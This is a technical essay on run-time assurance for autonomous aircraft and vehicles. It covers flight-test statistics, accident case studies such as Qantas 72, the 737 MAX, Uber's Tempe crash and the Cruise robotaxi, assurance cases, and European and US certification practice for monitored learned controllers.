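The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to fly experimental controllers. In 2023, machine-learning software flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA said in 2024 that the safety pilots aboard could switch the software off but had not needed to during the dogfights.

*X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026), a release carried by EIN Presswire, describes two further programmes the school ran in April 2026. In the first, HAVE HEAT, AI software used live infrared data to steer the aircraft towards an airborne target, which Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, identifies as a T-38 jet trainer. In the second, HAVE HOLIDAYS, the school installed an outside supplier's controller and tested enhanced safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits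 set by its users.

Software from outside suppliers is a good test of the idea behind run-time assurance, since the aircraft's operator may know little about how it works. The release does not report how often the rules intervened, how often they did so needlessly, or whether a safety pilot ever had to act because they failed. No pilot intervened in the dogfights, which is encouraging, but this is hard to turn into a rate without the number of engagements. It also does not show which protection, if any, kept the aircraft safe.

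Testing is spreading to other F-16s. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports flights of aircraft fitted with a kit that lets AI software control them. The tests are "human-on-the-loop", meaning a person supervises the software and can step in. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) also describes piloted flights.

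A safety pilot makes such flights acceptable but can hide how well the monitor works. If a learned controller puts the aircraft into a dive and the pilot takes over at 3,000 feet, the flight ends safely without testing a monitor set to intervene at 2,000 feet. Engineers can recover some of the lost information by simulating the rest of the flight from the moment of the takeover, with the controller still in command. Published results would be more useful if they listed the monitor's interventions, the pilot's takeovers, and the takeovers the monitor should have made unnecessary.

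### What flights can establish when danger is rare

Natural emergencies are too rare for a flight campaign to depend on them. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one in 100 emergencies requires 300 emergencies without a failure. The F-16 fleet has about one save a year, so it would need some 300 years to reach that number.

Engineers can instead provoke emergencies, and they can make most of them harmless by moving the boundary that the drone's monitor protects. If the boundary is an imaginary line across an empty field, a failed recovery only takes the drone over more grass. NASA's flights with in-flight risk assessment used imaginary buildings and crowds for the same reason. At one recovery every ten minutes, 3,000 recoveries take 500 flight hours.

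If all 3,000 recoveries succeed, they support the failure rate of one in 1,000 used in the risk estimate, but only for the same mix of conditions. The evidence for any one condition is much weaker. For example, if only 60 of the recoveries took place in strong gusts, the results are consistent with a failure rate of almost 5% there. A campaign should therefore concentrate on the conditions that analysis and simulation have identified as difficult, instead of repeating easy ones to increase the total.

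Simulation can cover far more cases than flight tests and expose weaknesses they may miss. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) proposes a ground-collision avoidance filter that prevented 99.88% of simulated collisions without nuisance interventions, which leaves a failure rate of about one in 830. At that rate, a campaign of 1,670 recoveries would include two failures on average, but there is a 13% chance it would include none.

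Each recovery also yields a measured margin, which is more informative than a pass or a fail. Suppose the drone stops on average 12 m short of the boundary in 100 recoveries, with a standard deviation of 3 m. If the margins follow a normal distribution, the drone would cross the boundary about three times in 100,000 recoveries. A hundred recoveries are too few to confirm that the distribution holds that far from the average, so the applicant should not use this figure as a failure rate. The recoveries can still show that the model is wrong. If it predicts an average of 20 m, engineers have to explain the 8 m difference before they rely on its results for rarer cases.

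Testers can use flights without provoked emergencies to measure nuisance interventions. The monitor can run with no authority over the controls and record when it would have acted, as NASA's risk-assessment system did on its first 61 flights. This exposes the monitor to real sensor noise, weather and traffic at little risk. Only flights with an active monitor can show what the untrusted function does after an intervention.

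Some problems will appear only in service. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, the test squadron was still testing fixes to issues found in the field after Air Force pilots had flown the F-16 campaign and while the fleet was using the system. An operator therefore needs to keep recording interventions after approval, along with the flight data from before and after each one, so that engineers can determine whether the intervention was necessary and how much margin remained.

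## How protective functions have failed in service

Accident reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Like safety monitors, the systems in this section override or back up another controller. Most of them worked as specified, and the accidents happened because an assumption behind the specification was wrong.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore towards Perth when its flight control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the command to functions that protect the aircraft from too high an angle of attack. The wing stalls if this angle, measured between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes too large.

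Three units measured the angle of attack independently. For most quantities the computers used the median of the three readings, which one faulty unit cannot distort much. The positions of the angle-of-attack sensors made the median less suitable, so the computers averaged units 1 and 2 and used all three readings only to check for consistency. If unit 1 or 2 deviated from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next readings as valid.

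The accident followed from that last step:

1. Unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes, without marking them as invalid. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received a stream of mostly spurious warnings.
2. Two minutes later, a spike started the 1.2-second period.
3. Another spike was present when the period ended. It read 50.6°, and the average with unit 2 came to 26°.
4. The computers commanded 10° of nose-down elevator. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds.

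The manoeuvre threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

Airbus told the investigators that it had assumed the algorithm could withstand any fault in a single unit. The ATSB found no sign that anyone had formally stated this assumption in the safety assessment. Engineers introduced the flaw when they redesigned the algorithm, after pre-certification flight tests had exposed a problem with the first version. They tested the new version against that problem and other known ones, but not against repeated spikes, which the unit's manufacturer had not identified as a possible failure.

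The ATSB thinks engineers could probably have found the flaw by examining every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially at the transitions between modes. Similarly, a formal proof of a monitor would expose this flaw if it assumed one unit could send any values, but not if it covered only the failures on a supplier's list.

The flaw had caused one accident in 28 million flight hours, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous and found the rate acceptable under the certification rules. But one event is weak evidence of the true rate, which at 95% confidence could have been as high as 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, above the limit of 10⁻⁷.

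In 2006 the same unit, on the same aircraft, had already caused spurious stall warnings for half an hour. The crew switched it off, mechanics realigned and tested it, and it then worked normally. The ATSB considered it reasonable that nobody investigated further, since equipment faults are common and this one had not affected the flight path. But it found that manufacturers usually learned of a fault only if the operator sent them the unit, so patterns across several flights were easy to miss.

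Airbus first told crews to switch off a unit that behaved this way, and a crew did so within 28 seconds when the fault recurred on another A330 that December. Airbus then replaced the algorithm with one that has no 1.2-second period. If a source oscillates, the computers now reject it for the rest of the flight.

### The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) lowered the nose automatically to keep the aircraft away from a stall. It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, so it had less protection against a sensor fault. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists this reliance among the nine contributing factors in the Indonesian investigators' final report.

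On 29 October 2018 that sensor was misaligned on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. Five months later a similar malfunction led to a 737 MAX crash in Ethiopia that killed 157 people, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. Authorities then grounded the type.

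AVweb's *Lion Air* summarises the finding that Boeing misjudged how pilots would respond and gave them inadequate documentation. Several simultaneous alerts overwhelmed the crew. Boeing's assumption about pilots also affected the choice of sensors. A designer can justify relying on one sensor if pilots reliably correct false commands, because the effects of those commands are then less severe. Otherwise, a single failed sensor can destroy the aircraft, which the rules for airliners forbid. An assessor who accepts an optimistic estimate of human response may therefore also accept too little redundancy.

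MCAS also had too much authority. It could activate again a few seconds after the pilots had trimmed against it, so the limit on each activation did not cap the total trim it could apply.

As with Qantas, the problem had appeared on an earlier flight. The day before the accident, another crew had met the same nose-down commands on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Their entry in the aircraft's log did not fully describe the event. Bellamy (2019) lists poor pilot reporting and weak oversight of certification among the causes that the investigators identified.

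The version of MCAS that returned to service from late 2020 compares two angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to counter it. If the sensors disagree, MCAS switches itself off, because the readings alone don't show which one is wrong. That is acceptable when trained pilots are flying an otherwise sound aircraft. A monitor that guards an unproven function cannot switch itself off, because the function would continue without protection. It needs a third source, or it must start a recovery that doesn't depend on the disputed measurement.

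### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

The protective functions did not act at all in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Uber's experimental software was driving a modified Volvo with one operator aboard when the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. According to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as described by Fortune (2018), the car's sensors detected her about six seconds before impact. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle, and did not determine that the car needed emergency braking until 1.3 seconds before impact.

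Even then the car did not brake, because Uber had disabled emergency braking while its software was driving. Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality* reports that this was done to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking were also inactive, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber relied on the operator to brake, but Automotive Fleet notes that the system was not designed to alert her. Police concluded that she had been watching a television programme.

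The car had enough room to stop. At roughly 40 mph, it covered more than 100 m in those six seconds. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a one-second delay needs about 41 m to stop from that speed.

Uber's decision removed the harm from nuisance interventions from the hazard formula, but it raised the probability that the protection would fail in a dangerous situation to 1, leaving only the operator to intervene. In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the software's design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber later kept the Volvo's own braking system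 active during tests.

### Ford BlueCruise and the driver as the last protection

A protective function can fail to cover a situation even when it is switched on. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026) examines two night-time crashes from early 2024 in which Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people in total. BlueCruise steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

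Ford designed its adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid needless braking. A separate emergency braking system could respond to stationary vehicles at any speed, but only if the camera and radar together detected them with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to reach that confidence in conditions like these.

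Hands-free driving was nevertheless available up to 80 mph. In ASTM's terms, the intended operation extended beyond coverage, leaving the driver as the only recovery function for a stopped car at night. One of the cars identified the stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, from 49 feet away.

The driver-monitoring function was also weak. It alerted drivers after they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, and a brief glance ahead reset the timer. At the 74.7 mph of the first crash, a car travels 167 m in five seconds. In the second crash, the system recorded the driver as looking ahead, but she was probably using a phone held in her line of sight, and she had also been drinking. The system measured gaze direction, which is only a rough indication of whether a driver is ready to take over. She was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. At the speed limit,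 she would have had nearly eight seconds to see the stopped car instead of five.

The NTSB recommended that Ford prevent drivers from using BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, limit how far cars may exceed the speed limit, and detect repeated short distractions. Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures, according to Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. This does not contradict the NTSB's criticism, which concerns the design. According to ArcaMax, Ford said that newer versions already require emergency braking to be on.

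In a more recent case, in June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. The driver said the self-driving software had been on, but the NTSB reported in July that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator fully (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). The NTSB did not suggest that a protective function malfunctioned. But a monitor that a person can override at any time cannot protect against that person's mistakes, so assessors have a reason to ask which commands take priority.

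### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car's protective manoeuvre harmed a pedestrian. A human-driven car hit her and threw her into the path of the driverless car, which was operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises an engineering review of the accident. The robotaxi slowed slightly, struck her, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped. She had dropped out of view of the laser scanner that detected objects, and the software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision. The car therefore pulled over instead of staying put, and dragged her about 20 feet at 7.7 mph. A location error contributed, because the software did not register that the car was already in the lane beside the kerb.

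Pulling over after a collision is often safer than stopping in traffic, but Cruise's design assumed that the software could tell when a car should do so. In records held by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise describes the defect as the car possibly trying to pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". Krisher (2023) reports that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and that the new software would keep them stationary in similar cases.

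People can still be in danger after an autonomous system stops. Before a recovery function moves the system again, it needs new evidence that the path is clear, which the sensors may no longer be able to provide after a collision. If the software cannot determine where the person involved is, staying still is usually the better choice.

The accident also exposed a weakness in reporting. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The state complained that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement, according to Luu's condensed version of a law firm's report to the company's board. An authority therefore needs access to the recorded data as well as the operator's account.

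### Warning signs for an assessor

The table groups these failures by type. The signs in the third column were visible, or could have been found, before anyone was hurt.

| Failure | Where it occurred | Sign visible before an accident | Design response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong inputs | Qantas 72, 737 MAX | An unexplained sensor fault that disappears on test; one sensor that can trigger the function alone; no tests of repeated faults or changes of mode | Compare independent sources, reject an erratic one for the rest of the trip, and prove the logic for any output from one faulty source |
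| Excess authority | 737 MAX, Qantas 72 | Repeated commands that add up to more than the crew or another controller can counter; a severity rating that depends on a quick human response | Limit the size, number and total effect of interventions |
| Disabled protection | Tempe, BlueCruise | A switch-off or speed limit introduced to stop false alarms; an operating range wider than the protected range | Lock out the untrusted function unless its protection is on, and reduce speed where detection is poor |
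| Unavailable human | Tempe, BlueCruise, 737 MAX | Long or frequent glances away; slow responses in trials with untrained or surprised people; a hazard that produces no alert | Provide a recovery that needs no human, or restrict operation to cases where measured response times are short enough |
| Harmful recovery | San Francisco | A manoeuvre chosen from an uncertain classification; no tests that begin after a collision or with damaged sensors | Check the path before every movement, and define a safe response for when the situation is unclear |

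Most of these accidents appear in more than one row. In Tempe, either working automatic brakes or an attentive operator might have made up for the lack of the other. The assessor should therefore look for cases where one weakness removes the safeguard against another. For example, a designer who switches off a protective function because of false alarms makes the system depend more on the human operator.

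Airlines deal with many sensor faults like the one in 2006, and almost none leads to an accident. An assessor cannot demand a full investigation of each, but can require the operator to record faults by individual unit, so that a second fault in the same unit is easy to spot, even two years later.

### How far these cases apply to learned functions

Most of these systems guarded against errors by people or conventional software. The A330's protections and MCAS were designed around pilots and autopilots, whose errors engineers have studied for decades, and Ford's emergency braking backs up a driver. The Uber and Cruise cars relied on learned perception, but no independent monitor was switched on in Uber's Tempe crash. The accidents therefore provide good evidence about sensors, authority and handovers, but little about whether an assured monitor can contain a neural network's errors.

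They also give no failure rates, except for Qantas 72, for which the ATSB had the fleet's flying hours. The table cannot show which type of failure is most common, or whether a protective function prevented more harm than it caused.

Successful interventions leave fewer records than failures do. The A330's algorithm filtered out almost all the false readings on the accident flight and let none affect the flight path in 2006, yet investigators examined that success only because people were later hurt. The F-16's saves are unusual because someone counts each one. Successes on the roads appear mainly as statistics. A speech published by the NTSB cites an insurance institute's finding that rear-end crashes fell by 50% in cars with both collision warning and automatic braking. This is strong evidence that such systems help overall, but without details of individual interventions, an assessor cannot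 tell how much margin remained or how many were needless.

Even crashes can go unrecorded. The NTSB found that Ford's data link did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, and that no federal rule required cars to record how partial automation behaved. Manufacturers also differed in how many incidents they reported and how they learned of them, so a manufacturer with few reported crashes may have a safer system or just collect less information.

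## Presenting the case to the certifying authority

After the tests, the applicant must turn the results into an argument that an authority can accept or reject. In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) defines certification as a judgement that using a given system in a given context will not pose unacceptable risks. The judgement rests on claims about possible harm, evidence such as tests and analyses, and an argument that connects the two. Rushby observes that DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, concentrates on the evidence and leaves the claims and the argument largely implicit. For example, it requires a demanding kind of code-coverage test without making clear whether a good result should show that the testing was adequate, that the requirements were good, or that the code does nothing unintended.

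Relying on prescribed tests works for conventional software because long experience supports them. A monitor around a neural network has no such record, so the applicant should write out the whole argument. Engineers call this document an assurance case, or a safety case if it covers only safety.

### From the top claim to the evidence

For the drone, the top claim might be that it crosses its boundary less than once in 100,000 flight hours, whatever the untrusted function commands, as long as wind, weight and speed stay within stated limits. Six other claims support this claim.

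| Claim | Main evidence | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The envelope is valid | Braking tests with the heaviest load and weakest battery | A gust exceeds the assumed limit |
| The monitor detects danger in time | Proof of its rule, a check of the generated code, timing tests | The position reading freezes and the input manager takes a second to notice |
| The recovery works | Provoked recoveries in flight, with measured margins | Hot motors brake less than cold ones |
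| Shared failures are rare enough | Separate sensors, and an analysis of common power, processors and software | Interference disables both position sources |
| The health information is sound | Tests with damaged motors, and an assured measurement of braking | A motor fails only under full load |
| The assumptions still hold in service | Records of wind, braking, delays and interventions | The operator moves the drone to a gustier site |

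The claims depend on one another. For example, when a motor fault reduces the guaranteed braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the first claim is true only if the health function reports the fault and the monitor raises its threshold.

Rushby proposes writing each step as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R.

This means that if the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true, the design S meets the requirement R. For the drone, S includes a trigger threshold of 83 m at 20 m/s, and R is that the drone stops before the boundary. The assumptions are that the drone brakes at 4 m/s² in still air, that wind adds no more than 0.5 m/s² towards the boundary, that the position error is at most 5 m, and that braking starts within half a second. Some writers on assurance cases prefer to qualify the conclusion with words such as "presumably". Rushby objects that automated provers cannot work with such words. If the doubts are written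 as assumptions, engineers can ask what would make each one false and what would happen then, and can check some of them in flight.

### Finding the weakest link

A safety case should identify the claim that has the least support. The applicant can find it by calculating how wrong each estimate can be before the top claim fails. Suppose the applicant estimates that faults in the monitor or the recovery function cause 10⁻⁶ boundary crossings per hour, and that errors in a position source shared with the untrusted function cause 5 × 10⁻⁶. The total is 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the top claim's limit of 10⁻⁵. Doubling the first estimate raises the total to 7 × 10⁻⁶, which is still within the limit, but doubling the second instead raises it to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is over the limit. In this case, a second position source would help more than further proof of the monitor's code.

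For a monitor that needs only position and speed, the claim about shared failures is probably the weakest part of the argument in most cases, because their rate is estimated mainly by judgement. If the threshold depends on a diagnosis, the health claim is even weaker than that.

When the untrusted function is a perception network, the claim that monitors will detect its wrong outputs is usually the first to fail. In the landing-image study, three monitors together missed about half of them. A well-organised argument makes such a shortfall easier to see but does not improve detection.

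### Rushby's proposal for runtime certification

Traditional certification requires the software, its context and all the supporting evidence in final form. Developers now often settle a system's configuration only when they integrate or load the software, or even while it is running, and adaptive software changes in use. Rushby therefore proposed that some of the evidence could also come from operation. He called this "runtime certification", a name he admitted was provocative. His proposal was new in using the assurance case to decide what to monitor. The proposal involves three kinds of monitoring.

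The monitor checks whether the theorem's assumptions still hold, but some assumptions cannot be checked this way. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth made a series of wild excursions after its air data and inertial unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart algorithm relied on the assumption that at most one would be faulty. To check that assumption, the unit would have had to identify the faulty accelerometers, which is not always feasible.

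Engineers record how the program behaves during testing, such as the order in which it carries out operations, and the monitor reports any departure from that record as an anomaly. An anomaly can reveal a problem that the listed assumptions don't cover. It may also mean only that the testers never tried the situation. In that case, Rushby would log the event to show where the testing was inadequate, instead of starting a recovery.

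The monitor checks safety properties of the whole aircraft. Rushby expects little benefit from monitoring low-level software requirements, because certified software usually meets them. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of moving the fuel was giving correct commands but could not transmit them. The backup did not take over because it was set to do so only if both fuel computers failed. The requirements were at fault, so checking the computers against them would not have revealed the problem. A monitor that checked for a minimum amount of fuel in each tank feeding an engine could have raised the alarm.

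Rushby also gives an example of a local check that did harm. In 1997 the pilots of an Airbus A300 were recovering from a major upset when their displays went blank. The display system had measured a roll rate above 40° per second, treated it as implausible and reset itself, but the roll rate was real. An assessor should therefore ask whether a real emergency could produce the readings that each plausibility check rejects.

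Rushby says that run-time methods should not replace assurance before use, because traditional methods work well in the conditions designers anticipate, where accidents seldom occur. He wants run-time evidence for unanticipated conditions, such as major structural damage, in which adaptive software might try to keep control.

An applicant can rely on Rushby's proposal only to a limited extent, because his adaptive software would act in emergencies that the original certification did not cover, whereas run-time assurance lets an unproven function operate on every flight. The drone's records can show that braking, delays and wind stayed within the assumed limits on past flights, but they cannot justify the first flight, and they give little evidence about a full-speed recovery until the drone has needed one.

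### Self-certification when conditions change

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues at the University of Liverpool and Heriot-Watt University address what should happen when the vehicle or its surroundings change after approval. They define self-certification as assessing whether a system "remains within the bounds under which it was certified". They say the system should detect when it is leaving those bounds, or is about to, and act to keep the problem from getting worse, but they do not expect it to certify itself again for new conditions.

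Their design gives the decision-making software four models. The safety model contains the limits and assumptions from the original safety case. The self model describes what each component should do and how healthy it is, and prognosis keeps this model up to date. The task model lists the work to be done, and the interaction model describes the information the system must give people.

In their example, a drone must send its flight status to the ground at least once a second. The self model defines the antenna as working if and only if it can both send and receive. Health monitoring finds that the antenna is damaged, and a monitor infers that the drone cannot send and reports a violation. The decision-making software then looks for another way to continue safely, and makes an emergency landing if it finds none.

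The monitor's conclusion does not follow from the definition, because an antenna that can send but not receive also counts as not working, and a drone with that fault may still be meeting its requirement. Fisher and colleagues recognise this possibility and rely on the software to detect it afterwards. In a less carefully designed program, the same step could cause an unnecessary emergency landing. The self model therefore needs the same scrutiny as the monitor.

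Both proposals take their monitored conditions from the safety case. Rushby uses the monitoring results as evidence for certification, while Fisher and colleagues use them to decide whether an existing certificate still applies. An authority can accept the second use more easily if the vehicle can only continue, restrict itself or stop, according to rules the assessor has approved, than if the software may invent a new way to complete the mission that nobody has assessed. Fisher and colleagues propose an architecture but report no trial of it. They would write the first monitors by hand, since extracting limits automatically from long, informal safety cases is likely to be extremely complex.

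### European rules and the unfinished industry standard

EASA has proposed rules for AI but has not finished them. Its first Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026) and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

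The notice sets general standards, which a second proposal will connect to the existing regulations for each part of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned year for the second proposal, but in September Ryan still described it as forthcoming. Until it takes effect, an applicant cannot rely on the general standards alone to get an aircraft approved.

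EASA also classifies AI by its authority. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems cooperate with people or act under their oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. According to Ryan, the first proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. An unmanned aircraft flown by a neural network, with only an automatic monitor to stop it, would belong in Level 3. EASA first explored that level in a draft concept paper, which also added reinforcement learning. The agency released the draft in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Applicants can use the draft to see what the agency may ask for, but it is not yet a rule.

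Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists safety risk mitigation among the elements of the proposed framework, along with technical robustness and human oversight. The previous issue of EASA's concept paper gives mitigation its own chapter, and a safety monitor fits under that heading. The applicant still has to agree with EASA early on whether a monitor can make up for missing evidence about the network or only adds protection to a network that has passed its own assessment. Run-time assurance in its full form requires EASA to accept the monitor as making up for missing evidence.

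EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities makes a similar argument about software tools. If an approved organisation uses an AI tool and verifies its outputs fully and independently, the tool may not need qualification. If the organisation relies on the outputs without such a check, the tool must meet a standard that matches the risk. This resembles the logic of run-time assurance, but it applies to tools, not to functions that control an aircraft. Full verification would also be hard to show for a monitor that checks only the drone's position, because it does not verify the planner's outputs. The applicant would have to argue that the monitor checks everything that matters for safety.

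The industry standard for learned functions is late. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body, has worked on it since 2019 under the names ARP6983 (SAE) and ED-324 (EUROCAE). EUROCAE opened the draft for comment in August 2025. That month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two bodies to an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the publication target. In October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, use cases and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning should follow by the end of June 2027.

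EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes ED-324 as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. ED-324 is meant to assure the learned function, while run-time assurance is meant to make that unnecessary. An applicant who wants partial credit for the quality of the untrusted function could still combine the two, using ED-324 to support the claim about how often that function misbehaves and the monitor to limit the consequences.

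### Whether an authority accepts ASTM F3269

ASTM's publication of F3269 does not oblige any authority to accept it. An accepted means of compliance is a method the authority has agreed will show that a design meets particular rules. Such agreement can be specific. In a recent notice on small aeroplanes, the FAA accepted another ASTM standard, F3264-25, for 65 sections of its rules, according to AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*. It declined to accept some provisions on loss of control for all aircraft and limited the use of others. Electric aeroplanes and seaplanes need additional consideration. Manufacturers may propose other methods, but the FAA must agree to them.

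An applicant who wants to rely on F3269 should be able to show which authority accepts it, for which rules and for which type of aircraft. Acceptance of F3264-25 would help only if that standard incorporated F3269 for the rules in question. Without a document showing acceptance, the applicant has to propose F3269 as its own method of compliance and persuade the authority to accept it for that project.

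The best-known systems provide technical evidence for run-time assurance, but none is a precedent for a civil approval that depends on F3269 to contain a neural network. Auto GCAS protects human pilots of military aircraft. Collins Aerospace's taxiing system and NASA's drones were demonstrations, and the learned controllers on the X-62A flew with safety pilots under military authority. An applicant who claims that such a precedent exists should name the product, the function and the terms of approval.

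The position in the United States is similar for AI in general. The FAA published an AI roadmap in 2024 and has since held at least one technical meeting on machine learning, in August 2025, but neither gives applicants a means of compliance.

### Small drones and passenger aircraft

Run-time assurance is easiest to approve where the aircraft can stop flying without hurting anyone. *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01* (sUAS News, 2021) reproduces the containment rule from EASA's special condition for light unmanned aircraft. The stricter part of the rule applies when the surrounding ground or airspace is much riskier than the area of operation and its buffer. The applicant must then show that the probability of the aircraft leaving the area is acceptable, given the harm that could result. In 2021 EASA had already received several applications for design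 checks on this point.

The safety argument for such a drone may rest mostly on a geofence and a device that ends the flight. If the drone flies over empty farmland next to a village, the untrusted autopilot can crash it in a field without endangering anyone. The authority mainly needs evidence that the monitor measures position reliably, that it triggers early enough to allow for drift, and that the device works even if the autopilot has failed. If the drone leaves its area once in 10,000 hours and one such exit in 1,000 injures somebody, injuries occur once in ten million hours.

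On a passenger aircraft, the recovery function has to keep the aircraft flying, avoid terrain and traffic, and land it or hand it to a pilot who can, because ending the flight is not a recovery. Any failed recovery may kill everyone aboard, so the chance of harm after a failure is close to one, not one in 1,000. To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour, failed recoveries must be 100,000 times rarer than the drone's exits.

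Relying on the crew for recovery does not remove the problem. EASA warns authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and advises them to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. A plausible first use on passenger aircraft is therefore a function that an assured conventional system can take over at any moment, with a monitor that does not need to interpret images. The evidence for other uses has much larger gaps.

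### How California approves driverless cars

Road authorities in the United States depend more on action after a vehicle enters service. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can seek a recall if a defect appears. California also requires a permit to operate driverless cars on public roads, and the state can suspend that permit.

Under this arrangement, California could suspend Cruise's permit within weeks of the accident, without first proving which component was at fault, but the car had already made the harmful manoeuvre on the road.

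An aviation authority could use permits of this kind alongside certification. It might first allow a monitored drone to fly over empty land, then near buildings, and extend the permit only when the operator's records support the next step. These flights would produce useful evidence about wind, nuisance interventions and sensor faults. For passenger aircraft, such permits would be a poor substitute for evidence gathered before use, because a defect in the recovery function could kill hundreds of people before anyone withdrew the permit.

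### Duties after approval

EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage declining performance, changes in the data, misuse, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour after a system enters service. For a monitored aircraft, the most useful record is the log of the monitor's interventions. Each entry should include the flight data around the event and identify the software versions and individual sensors in use. The log also has to show that the monitor was running, because a flight without interventions could mean either that the monitored function behaved well or that the monitor had failed.

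The operator then compares the records with the numbers in the safety case. Suppose the approval is based on one intervention per 1,000 flight hours and the fleet flies 10,000 hours a month. The operator would expect an average of ten interventions a month. If 16 or more trigger a review, chance alone will cause one in about 5% of months. If the true rate doubles, the first month has an 84% chance of triggering a review. These figures assume that interventions occur independently, so a single storm that affects many aircraft could also cause a review.

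A fleet total can hide one defective aircraft. In a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 100 hours a month, an aircraft should have an intervention about once in ten months. By chance, some aircraft in the fleet would have three interventions in the same month in about 1.5% of months. The operator should therefore take an aircraft with three in a month out of service and inspect its sensors, even if the fleet's total is normal.

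Other events warrant action the first time they occur. If the drone leaves its recoverable set while all the stated assumptions hold, the proof, the code or the model contains an error. Every aircraft with the same monitor has the same defect, so one event is enough to justify suspending the untrusted function across the fleet. If an assumption failed instead, for example because the wind exceeded the assumed limit, the authority can restrict operation to calmer weather while engineers reconsider the limit.

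The approval should specify these responses in advance, including who may order them and how quickly the operator must comply. An operator has a commercial reason to classify an intervention as a nuisance, since it could lose its permit if a series of them were classified as dangerous. The approval should therefore let the authority check a sample of these classifications against the recordings.

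After retraining the untrusted function, the applicant should compare the new version's intervention rate, and the situations that cause interventions, with those of the old version, first in simulation and then on a small part of the fleet. The old version should remain available so that the operator can return to it if the new one triggers the monitor too often.
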